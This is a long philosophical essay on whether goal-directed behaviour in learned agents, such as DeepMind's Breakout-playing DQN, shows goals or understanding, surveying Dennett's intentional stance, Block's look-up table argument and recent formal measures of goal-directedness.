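# Does goal-directed behaviour show that a learned agent understands?

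## What it takes to get from winning play to understanding

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired in training, not one that a programmer wrote. Some learned agents play games so well, over so many moves, that spectators say the agent wants a corner or is setting a trap, as they would say of a person. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much of this talk is true, partly because they disagree about what goes on inside the programs and partly because they disagree about what "goal" and "understand" mean. Both disputes arise even over a simple video game.

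In the Atari 2600 game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks. The player scores when the ball hits a brick, which then vanishes, and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that a deep Q-network (DQN) from their company, Google DeepMind, had found a better strategy than steady bouncing. The agent first dug a tunnel through one end of the wall. The ball then went up the tunnel and bounced around behind the wall, knocking out bricks from there. DeepMind had given the agent only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. The tunnel appeared after 600 episodes of training, according to Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*. According to a recollection of Hassabis's that Lyre (2019) passes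 on in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Atari players already knew the trick but the developers did not, so nobody at DeepMind had built it in deliberately.

The agent's tunnel can be read in three ways, and a video of the agent playing would look the same in all three cases. Kumaran and Hassabis counted the tunnel among its "surprisingly far-sighted strategies", which, taken literally, means that the agent works away at one end of the wall now for the sake of a long run of bricks later. A more deflationary reading is that the agent has a useful reflex. Certain patterns of pixels set off certain paddle movements, training kept the movements that earned points, and those movements together produce the tunnel. The third reading is that the agent understands the game, in that it grasps why a ball trapped above the wall goes on hitting bricks.

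### How the Breakout agent learned

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) had set out the method two years earlier. The agent received the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A neural network turned these into one number for each available action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest number. An agent's policy is this mapping from what it observes to what it does. On Breakout the agent chose an action every fourth frame, or about 15 times a second.

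The numbers are estimates of future reward. Reward is the number that a training procedure uses to reinforce some actions over others. In these games it was the change in score, except that during training Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so all bricks counted the same regardless of their point value. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a situation. DQN's version, written Q(s, a), gives the estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, for example, a brick 30 actions away (two seconds of play) is worth about 0.74 of a brick now.

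Training makes the estimates agree with one another. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s′*. The procedure then computes a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* now available. It nudges Q(s, a) so as to shrink the squared difference between the two. If the ball has just hit a brick and the network rates the best next action at 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and an estimate that stood at 4 goes up. The procedure applies these corrections to fragments of earlier play, drawn at random from a store of the latest million frames. In the beginning all the agent's actions were random. The share fell to one in ten over the first million frames and stayed there for the remaining nine million.

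The learning rule could produce a tunnel without any planning. Eventually a stray ball gets through a gap at the edge and bounces around behind the wall, earning rewards in quick succession. The corrections raise the value of the screens just before the ball went through. Later corrections raise the value of earlier screens, in which the gap is only half open, and eventually of the screens showing the first shots at the edge. This sequence is a reconstruction from the learning rule, not a record of what happened at DeepMind. The network doesn't repeat this process during play. It computes a value for each available action and the agent takes the one with the highest value, so any foresight in that choice comes from training.

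An agent that plans forms possible sequences of actions and evaluates their predicted consequences before it chooses. To do this, it needs a world model, an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and how actions change it. Mnih and colleagues describe their algorithm as "model-free" because it learns directly from samples of play and never explicitly constructs an estimate of how the game works. That term describes the algorithm, and something that works like a partial model might still form in the network's weights. Researchers would have to examine the trained network to find out.

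The 2013 agent averaged 168 points on Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player and 1.2 for random play. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists later agents that scored between 790 and 864 points, the score at which the game ends. The 2013 agent's failures are more informative. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it averaged 1,705 points to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed such failures to games that demand a strategy extending over long time scales, so "far-sighted" seems to overstate what the agent could do.

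Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is a mistake to conclude that an agent is after reward just because everything in training pushes towards more reward. He would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably preferred getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he sees no general reason why training should produce such an agent. For example, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

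How far this applies to DQN is debatable. Turner later limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, whereas DQN fits its estimates to reward and derives its policy from them. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the online writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms. Whoever is right, the trained network needs no reward to play. If someone disconnected the reward signal, the paddle would move exactly as before, because the policy depends only on the screen. Reward shaped the agent, but whether anything in the agent represents reward, broken bricks or a tunnel is a separate question.

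### Four claims about one tunnel

Someone who sees the tunnel and says that the agent knows what it is doing could mean any of four things, each stronger than the last:

1. The agent reliably produces an outcome.
2. Its behaviour is goal-directed: it adjusts to changed circumstances so as to bring that outcome about.
3. It represents the goal: an internal state stands for the outcome and steers action towards it.
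4. It understands: it grasps how things in the game depend on one another.

Reliably reaching an outcome doesn't show that a system has a goal. A marble released in a bowl ends up at the bottom every time, but few people would say that it was trying to. Okasha (2022) discusses the marble in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, a review of attempts to define goal-directedness. One tradition looks for two outward marks, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means reaching the outcome by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means compensating for disturbances along the way. The marble is a problem for this tradition because it too reaches the bottom from wherever it starts. Defenders of the approach added a further condition to exclude such cases, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. His larger complaint is that no version of the approach excludes the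 marble while also identifying a single goal for each process and allowing for goals that are never reached.

Game-playing programs are a clearer example. Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with a program that, by their description, relied heavily on finding one fixed sequence of states that exploited the game. On Space Invaders the other program scored 1,145, slightly more than the 1,075 DQN scored in its best single game, but they thought such a strategy was unlikely to work if the game were randomly disturbed. A Breakout program of this kind would dig a perfect tunnel by replaying a stored list of paddle movements from a fixed starting position of the ball. If the ball started somewhere else, the paddle would make the same movements and miss.

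DQN does better than that. Mnih and colleagues tested it with about one action in twenty chosen at random, so its average score of 168 means that it regularly recovered from those random moves. This is some evidence of persistence, but not much, because the bricks and the paddle were where they had been in training. Later tests on altered versions of Breakout probed persistence more stringently.

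Even if the agent's play is goal-directed in this sense, the agent could lack any representation of the goal. An agent that only followed the rule "send the ball towards the thinnest part of the wall" would recover from slips, and would even finish a tunnel that somebody else had begun, without representing a ball behind the wall. Okasha describes a living example, the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes long detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey on the way. Experiments indicate that it chooses which way to move at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, although it appears to survey the ground and plan a route.

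The design of DQN makes a similar story easy to believe. The 2013 agent saw only the last four frames, which cover less than a third of a second, so it could not remember having started a tunnel. If it carried on with one, it did so because the half-dug tunnel was on the screen. Its value estimates are not obviously goals either. Mnih and colleagues plotted them for a stretch of Seaquest. The estimate jumps when an enemy appears, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and falls back once the enemy has gone. The network is evidently tracking something, but the estimate is a forecast of how well things will go, and a forecast need not contain any state that represents the thing to be achieved.

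A test from the study of animal behaviour bears on the reflex reading. Okasha reports the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criterion that an action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. This is more demanding than plasticity and persistence, and requires roughly what the third claim in the list asserts. A rat that goes on pressing a lever for food after experimenters have put it off that food is acting from habit. If bricks stopped being worth anything, a DQN whose training had finished would go on knocking them out, since it could detect the change only through the screen. By Dickinson's standard, the tunnel looks like a very elaborate habit.

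Showing that an agent represents a goal would not show that it understands. If researchers found a state inside the network that stood for "ball behind the wall", and altering it changed the paddle's movements to match, the agent would have a goal in a fairly full sense. But a child whose brother has told her to get the ball behind the wall also has that goal, and she may not know that it works because the ball keeps bouncing between the top of the screen and the remaining bricks, where she cannot miss it. Without knowing this, she would keep digging through the wall even if the ball could fly out through the top of the screen.

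Each item on the list doesn't always require the one before it. As Okasha observes, people who plainly have goals pursue them erratically, swap them or give up, so a creature can represent a goal and show little persistence. Similarly, someone who could explain the tunnel perfectly may react too slowly to dig one.

### What makes it so, and how anyone could tell

People talk past each other about such cases because they confuse two questions. The evidential question is whether the agent's behaviour gives us reason to think it understands. The constitutive question is whether understanding is nothing more than behaving in the right way.

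Okasha finds the same confusion in the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an internal program guides it. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so our judgements about what is goal-directed must rest on something else, and he looked for a definition in terms of behaviour. This confuses how people can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it goal-directed. People could identify gold by its colour, for example, long before anyone could say what made it gold.

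Applied to Breakout, the distinction allows for combinations of views that a plain "does it understand?" hides. One person may hold that the tunnel is evidence of understanding but not understanding itself, just as a limp is evidence of a sore foot. That person will want to look inside the network. Another may hold that understanding consists in behaving aptly across a wide enough range of situations, and still be unimpressed because the tunnel is one trick in one unaltered game. That person will want to change the game and see how the agent plays. But if one stipulates that real and merely apparent intentions would never differ in behaviour, then no behavioural experiment can provide evidence of which is present, as Okasha says of the debate about animals.

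Even if we treat behaviour purely as evidence, the tunnel supports understanding only to the extent that an agent that understands is more likely to produce one than an agent that doesn't. The learning rule could plausibly produce a tunnel without understanding at any stage, so the tunnel alone is very weak evidence of understanding.

### What there is to understand

"The game" also covers several things an agent might or might not understand. One is the rules. Nobody stated them to DQN, and whatever it has in their place came from pixels, rewards and a signal that the game had ended. Many people, by contrast, can recite the rules of a game they play badly. Another is why a move works, which the child with the helpful brother doesn't understand.

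An agent could maximise its training reward and still be slightly wrong about what counts as winning. In Breakout, winning is measured by the score, and bricks can differ in value, but the clipped reward used in training counted every hit as 1. If one shot would hit a few valuable bricks and another would hit more low-value ones, the second would earn more training reward even when the first would add more to the score.

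Finally, an agent might understand what it is doing, for example that it is digging a tunnel, or that it is playing a game at all. Lyre raises this last possibility when he asks whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, actually plays Go. DQN outputs only values for joystick actions, so it can't describe its own play. That doesn't settle whether it has this kind of understanding, but any case that it does has to rest on something other than the agent's own reports.

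There are four main positions. Interpretationists, of whom the philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold that an agent has a goal if attributing one to it predicts and explains its behaviour well, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. Representationalists reply that the agent must have internal states with the right content and the right causal role, however its play looks from outside. Many theorists of understanding hold that an agent must not only have a goal but also grasp how things depend on one another, though they disagree about what grasping consists in. A fourth group denies that skilled play is understanding when the game means nothing to the player and the player has nothing at stake in it. Some of these critics draw on John Searle's Chinese room argument that a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese.

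## The view that goal-like behaviour is enough

Daniel Dennett based his version of interpretationism on how people predict the moves of a chess computer. In "Intentional Systems" (1971) he described three methods, which he called stances. A player taking the physical stance works out what the machine will do next from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. Nobody could do this during a game, but in principle it works for any machine, even a broken one. A player taking the design stance reads the program, assumes that the hardware runs it properly and follows the steps through.

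A chess player who takes the intentional stance towards a computer predicts its moves without considering its circuits or code. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, quotes Dennett's account of this method, in which the player works out a reasonable reply, given the computer's information about the position, and expects the computer to make it. If she has left her queen undefended where a knight can take it, she expects to lose it, whether the program examines millions of positions or only three. Her prediction relies on the assumptions that the program aims to win, has information about where the pieces are, and is rationally designed.

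Dennett calls any object that people can successfully predict in this way an intentional system. On his view, there is no further question of whether the program really wants to win. Mind Hacks' *dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises him as holding that differences between how the machine and a human player work are irrelevant to whether the machine is genuinely playing chess.

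For Dennett, the far-sighted and reflex readings of the Breakout tunnel can both be true. The reflex reading, in which pixels trigger paddle movements, takes the design stance. The far-sighted reading, in which the agent acts now to hit more bricks later, takes the intentional stance. The far-sighted reading may still predict badly. Someone who expected DQN to pursue long-range plans on Seaquest, for example, would have been wrong.

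### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's best-known example comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), his review of a book in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists in operations on sentence-like representations in the head. A chess programmer had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was useful because an opponent who believed it could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained no line to that effect. A program might play this way because it gives heavy weight to the number of squares its pieces attack, and the queen attacks the most. If the program has this belief at all, it has it because of how it plays.

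Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that attributions of belief are more than useful fictions, because they pick out something that is there whether or not anybody notices it. He illustrated this with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program had drawn them all to the same design, ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, and had then added different amounts of noise. In the cleanest picture about one dot in a hundred was wrong, so someone could transmit it by stating the design and listing the nine or so exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900, so the exceptions take about 90 bits, compared with 900 for listing every dot. In the noisiest picture half the dots were wrong, which left no trace of the design, so nothing shorter than the full list would do. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than listing the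 data piece by piece.

Dennett applied the same test to chess. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours, and in principle one can build a chess-playing computer in it. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of an enormous number of cells over many generations, or by working out the best move. The second method is sometimes wrong but takes far less calculation. An observer who used only the first would predict every cell correctly without ever noticing that the computer was playing chess.

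Philosophers disagree about how realist this view is. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no deeper fact about which interpreter is right. Millhouse (2021) finds the account's commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test that requires a short program to be able to translate the physical system into the pattern. This would rule out cases where the pattern comes entirely from the interpreter, such as reading a chess game into the ripples on a pond.

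Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, started from how we interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, and for Davidson the speaker's beliefs are those that a fully informed interpreter would arrive at in this way. He held that only creatures with language have beliefs, a much stricter requirement than Dennett's, so DQN would not qualify however well it played.

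### Thermostats and lecterns

Dennett's test may be too easy to pass. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" the room is colder than that. Dennett himself offered the example of a lectern. If we say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answered that the beliefs and desires add nothing in this case, since everybody already knew the lectern would stay where it was.

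The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because attributing thoughts and wants to it does predict something. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks what could justify explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation also exists. Much of what Dennett writes sounds to him as if no justification is needed, so thermostats would count as having thoughts and wants. Bennett thinks Dennett needs to say instead that an explanation in terms of wants is worth having when it groups together behaviours that the mechanical explanation would treat separately.

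The thermostat fails this standard. Each time it switches on the heating, the same strip of metal has bent and closed the same switch, so "it wants the room warmer" picks out exactly the same events as "the strip bent and closed the switch". The chess program passes more easily. It may retreat its king in one game and give up a rook in another, by quite different routes through the code, and avoiding checkmate is what the two moves have in common. Bennett's condition is an improvement, but it makes the verdict depend on how the system works, because telling whether one mechanism unites a set of behaviours requires knowing something about that mechanism.

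### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a system that chooses whatever actions best serve some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to compute how probable it is that the system is an agent:

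P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each likelihood is an average over many candidates, because the observer does not know which goal the agent would have or which mapping the device would follow.

They tried this on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it heads for one of the balloons. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured the device hypothesis by a factor of more than 200 million. Following the walls also favoured the device hypothesis, although an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis. A clumsy journey to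 the blue balloon, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, still favoured the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple set of reactions would have got the triangle there.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Their most relevant example is AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves from the board position. It can play Go at a high level without looking ahead, so it is a reactive system. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win at Go takes one line. The researchers conclude that there can be strong reason to take the intentional stance toward an entirely reactive system. If they are right, DQN's lack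 of planning does not count against its having a goal.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In the grid experiment the devices were very simple, so the observer readily favoured the agent description wherever the route was complicated. If the observer instead allows every possible computer program as a device, some of those programs will work out the best action for a goal. Any agent can then also be described as a device, and that description is longer by a fixed amount, the length of the code that works out the action. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, which restores much of the difference between agents and devices. They present the answer as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also leave out the design stance, which programmers use most.

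### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how far a system's behaviour points towards a given goal, rather than whether the system is an agent. They cite Dennett as their inspiration. They define a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts the decision well.

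Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side it is on, and goes either left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time.

To score the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues first need a model of what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. They don't want to assume that it never errs, so for each level of success they take the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. For a single two-way choice, that policy turns towards the cheese with probability

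e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The value that best fits this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The next step is to take the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A model that gave each of the two outcomes a probability of ½ would get ln ½ ≈ −0.69 on every trial. The score is the improvement over this baseline, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. This equals ln 2 minus the entropy of an 80–20 split. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

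The general formula does the same for any number of decisions D:

MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | what is known at D) − log (1 / number of options at D) ) ].

Here MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π is the policy being examined, E_π is an average over the behaviour it produces, and the maximum is taken over all as-random-as-possible policies π*. Each extra decision raises the highest possible MEG, so a hundred two-way choices could yield up to 69 nats. This fits the intuition that an agent gives more evidence of having a purpose if it keeps to that purpose over a long game.

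The definition gives no credit for mindless regularity such as that of a mouse that always turns left. An observer could predict the mouse perfectly, but supposing that it is after the cheese wouldn't help, since it finds the cheese only half the time. The best β is therefore 0, and so is the score. The Breakout program that replays a fixed list of paddle movements would also score poorly once the ball's starting position varied. But a mouse that turns *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident, and they note that adding a minus sign would distinguish this mouse from one that turns towards the cheese equally often.

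They also computed the score for simulated agents on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made the agents' actions more random, the scores fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the scores fell even for the best possible agent in each version. The more policies succeed at a task, the less an observer can learn about purpose from success at it. The marble in the bowl from Okasha's review is the limiting case, because it can do only one thing.

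MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the observer's choices. The observer has to decide which outcomes to consider. If these include the system's own actions, every fixed policy gets the maximum score for "wanting" to act exactly as it does. If they omit the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. When the utility function is unknown, the method searches for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, though several may predict it equally well. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early move sends them to different parts of the grid. For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence. Although they start from Dennett, they suggest that looking inside a network might one day identify its goals more robustly.

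### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) attack the project with variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and random wandering is indistinguishable from a determined search. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse, and since it can't move, its random and optimal behaviour are the same. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

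These cases are weaker objections than they seem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system which cannot affect a utility function scores zero for it, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the proof covers the mouse without cheese and perhaps the stone. They object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence, zero is the right result. A mouse's behaviour in an empty corridor gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese, so an experimenter who wanted to find out would have to add some. The black hole case also scores zero if only the final outcome counts. If the utility function also rewards staying out of the hole a little longer, the direction may matter and the score may change. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly conclude that the answer depends on how the modeller describes the situation. They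 regard these first problems as technical and easily fixed.

Their more serious objection is that behaviour may not settle what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. If a goal can be described by a list of conditions, adding another condition gives a slightly different goal, and the behaviour observed so far may fit both. MacDermott and colleagues partly answer this with a theorem. If the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, then its score for cheese must be at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. This orders some of the candidates, but it systematically favours the nearer goal, here the cheese, even if the mouse would ignore cheese after a good meal.

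Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method models a single decision-maker in an environment that does not respond to it strategically. When two mice race for the same cheese, what one should do depends on how the other reasons, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Chess and Go are contests of this kind. An experimenter can avoid this problem by freezing the opponent's policy and treating the opponent as part of the environment, but the score is then relative to that opponent.

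Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The second classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that goals are not directly encoded. The result is weak support for that conclusion because, as they acknowledge, the classifier may have been unsuited to the job. Sorting points into two groups is also a minimal goal, and the experiment examined the networks' weights rather than their activity while pursuing a goal.

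Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept most of this, since he always defined an intentional system relative to somebody's strategy of prediction. A score can be relative without being arbitrary. Everyone who adopts MacDermott and colleagues' description of the corridor will get 0.19, just as everyone who uses the same frame of reference will get the same speed for a train. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas no rule converts a score for one description of a goal into a score for another, apart from special cases such as the theorem about hunger. So Rajcic and Søgaard's argument still allows predictive fit to be measured, but it makes it hard to say that the fit reveals *the* goal of the system.

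### Ability and effort

Both formal methods have trouble with an agent that tries hard and plays badly. Four months before Rajcic and Søgaard's paper, a group that included one of the designers of the mouse score had offered a way to separate trying from succeeding. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

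GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same capabilities − random performance).

They estimate the capabilities by testing the agent on parts of the task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring action that gave noisy results. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair would average 15 cm. If a model's accuracy at measuring single blocks implied that it could reach 17 cm on average, and its towers averaged 16 cm, its score would be ½. (The 17 cm and 16 cm figures are invented for illustration.) A model that measures poorly can still score 1 by making full use of the ability it has.

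The language models of early 2025 mostly fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. On a task of planning and building two towers, both scored very high, although neither did the task perfectly. GPT-4o scored lower because it was excellent at building when that was the whole task but did no better than the others on the combined task. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects something stable about each model.

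Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole, but the formula handles them oddly. The best a stone can do is what it does anyway, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the stone has no score. That may be more sensible than a score of zero, since it means the test doesn't apply.

The test also assumes that the model recognizes how the parts of the task fit together, and that a short task demands less motivation than a long one. If a model doesn't use its full ability on the short tasks either, the test will underestimate that ability and overestimate how fully the model uses it. The test also works only on agents that accept instructions, because an experimenter has to set them one part of a task at a time. DQN takes only the screen as input, so an experimenter couldn't tell it to aim just at the left-hand bricks and compare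 the results.

### Understanding as answering well

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) makes the corresponding behavioural claim about understanding rather than goals, and intends it as a definition as well as a test. It appeals to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's maxim that our whole conception of a thing consists in our conception of its practical effects. On this view, if two systems answer equally well across a domain, we learn nothing more about whether they understand it by examining their internals.

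A domain, in their framework, consists of a set of questions, a probability for each question's coming up, a set of possible answers (including "I don't know") and a rule that scores each answer between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the domain if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its average score is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7.
2. The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is at most some negligible threshold, for example 0.001.

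The second condition matters because a high average can hide absurd answers. If a pupil got nine sums out of ten right but answered "banana" to the tenth, her teacher would wonder whether she had understood the other nine. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow occasional lapses, because people who understand a subject have them too. Admitting ignorance can score well on an unsolved problem in mathematics, but it scores badly on 1 + 1.

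Ruling out rare failures takes many questions. If a system gives no ridiculous answers to *n* randomly drawn questions, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean answers, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, three times the threshold in the example. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb, which would cost $100,000 at $10 per human judgement. Explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. If a system shows the procedure by which it multiplies, the examiner can give it credit for many multiplications that nobody asked about. But this assumes that the system really used that procedure and would use it again, which is a claim about the system's internal workings, and Peirce's maxim was supposed to make those irrelevant.

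Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain by these conditions. Their framework covers only question answering, so it doesn't apply to an agent that only moves a paddle. A natural extension would treat each chess position as a question and each move as an answer, scored for quality. A program would then understand chess if it played well on average and almost never made absurd blunders. The result would depend heavily on which positions were included, since a program might pass on positions from ordinary games and fail on strange but legal ones.

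The definition does not restrict how a system finds its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a vast stored table. If the table were good enough, Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to say that the machine understands.

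## The view that the goal must be represented inside the agent

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, introduced his table-searching machine to refute the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaving intelligently. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He first made the idea as strong as he could. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Passing this test is a poor definition of intelligence because judges can be gullible or prejudiced. Block therefore removed the judge and considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

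His argument against the claim has six steps:

1. A person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations.
2. A large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a definite personality, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
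3. A simple machine could converse by searching the list. When somebody types A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints the next sentence, B. When the person answers C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, so it has the capacity in question.
5. Yet it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.
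6. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

Most of the disagreement is over the fifth step. Block supports it with a story in which Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Once we know his method, we can learn nothing about his own intelligence from his play.

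Chess players already use something like Block's machine. Endgame tablebases store the result of best play for practically every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that only looks up its moves in one can carry out a forced win lasting more than 500 moves. Nobody thought of those moves, since another program calculated the table by working backwards from finished games. On Block's view, the look-up program is still unintelligent. He says in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is elementary.

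### Why an impossible table still matters

One objection is that nobody could build the conversational machine. Block himself calculated the size of the table it would need. There are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the table needs (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe.

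Block answers that his target is a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. Someone might then defend the claim as a law of psychology instead. Block replies that if any law of nature rules out the table, it is presumably a law of physics about how much information fits into a given space, not a law of psychology. If matter were infinitely divisible, the table could fit inside a head without any change to human psychology.

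Dennett suggested amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the number of possibilities to be searched. Block points out that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it accepts his main point. He also thinks it is ambiguous, because it could require a system either to postpone the explosion or to avoid it altogether. Some version of his machine might meet the first requirement, and human beings might fail the second.

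Block's answer works against a definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal when behaviour is used as evidence. If each pixel in DQN's four frames can take 256 shades, there are about 10^68,000 possible inputs. The 2013 network had fewer than a million adjustable weights, so it can't have stored a separate answer for each input. When an agent copes with many situations it has never met, we can set the giant table aside and ask which more compact process produces its behaviour.

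Block says little about which processes would be enough for intelligence. He mentions a "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving, and he allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their processing were quite different from ours. Representationalists are more specific about goals, since they require an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps produce the behaviour.

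### What makes a state stand for something

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Others require only that the state raise the probability of P. Suppose a number computed inside DQN is high whenever the ball is above the wall and low otherwise. That number carries information about the ball, but the pixels on the screen do too, so carrying information is easy. Representations can also be mistaken, which a state that carries information in Dretske's strict sense can't be.

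Structural theories hold that a representation works like a map. Distances between symbols on a map match distances between towns, and an agent's internal states might be related to one another in the same way as the squares of a maze. An agent can use this kind of map to find detours and shortcuts. But many things share the same structure, so something besides structure must determine which maze the map represents.

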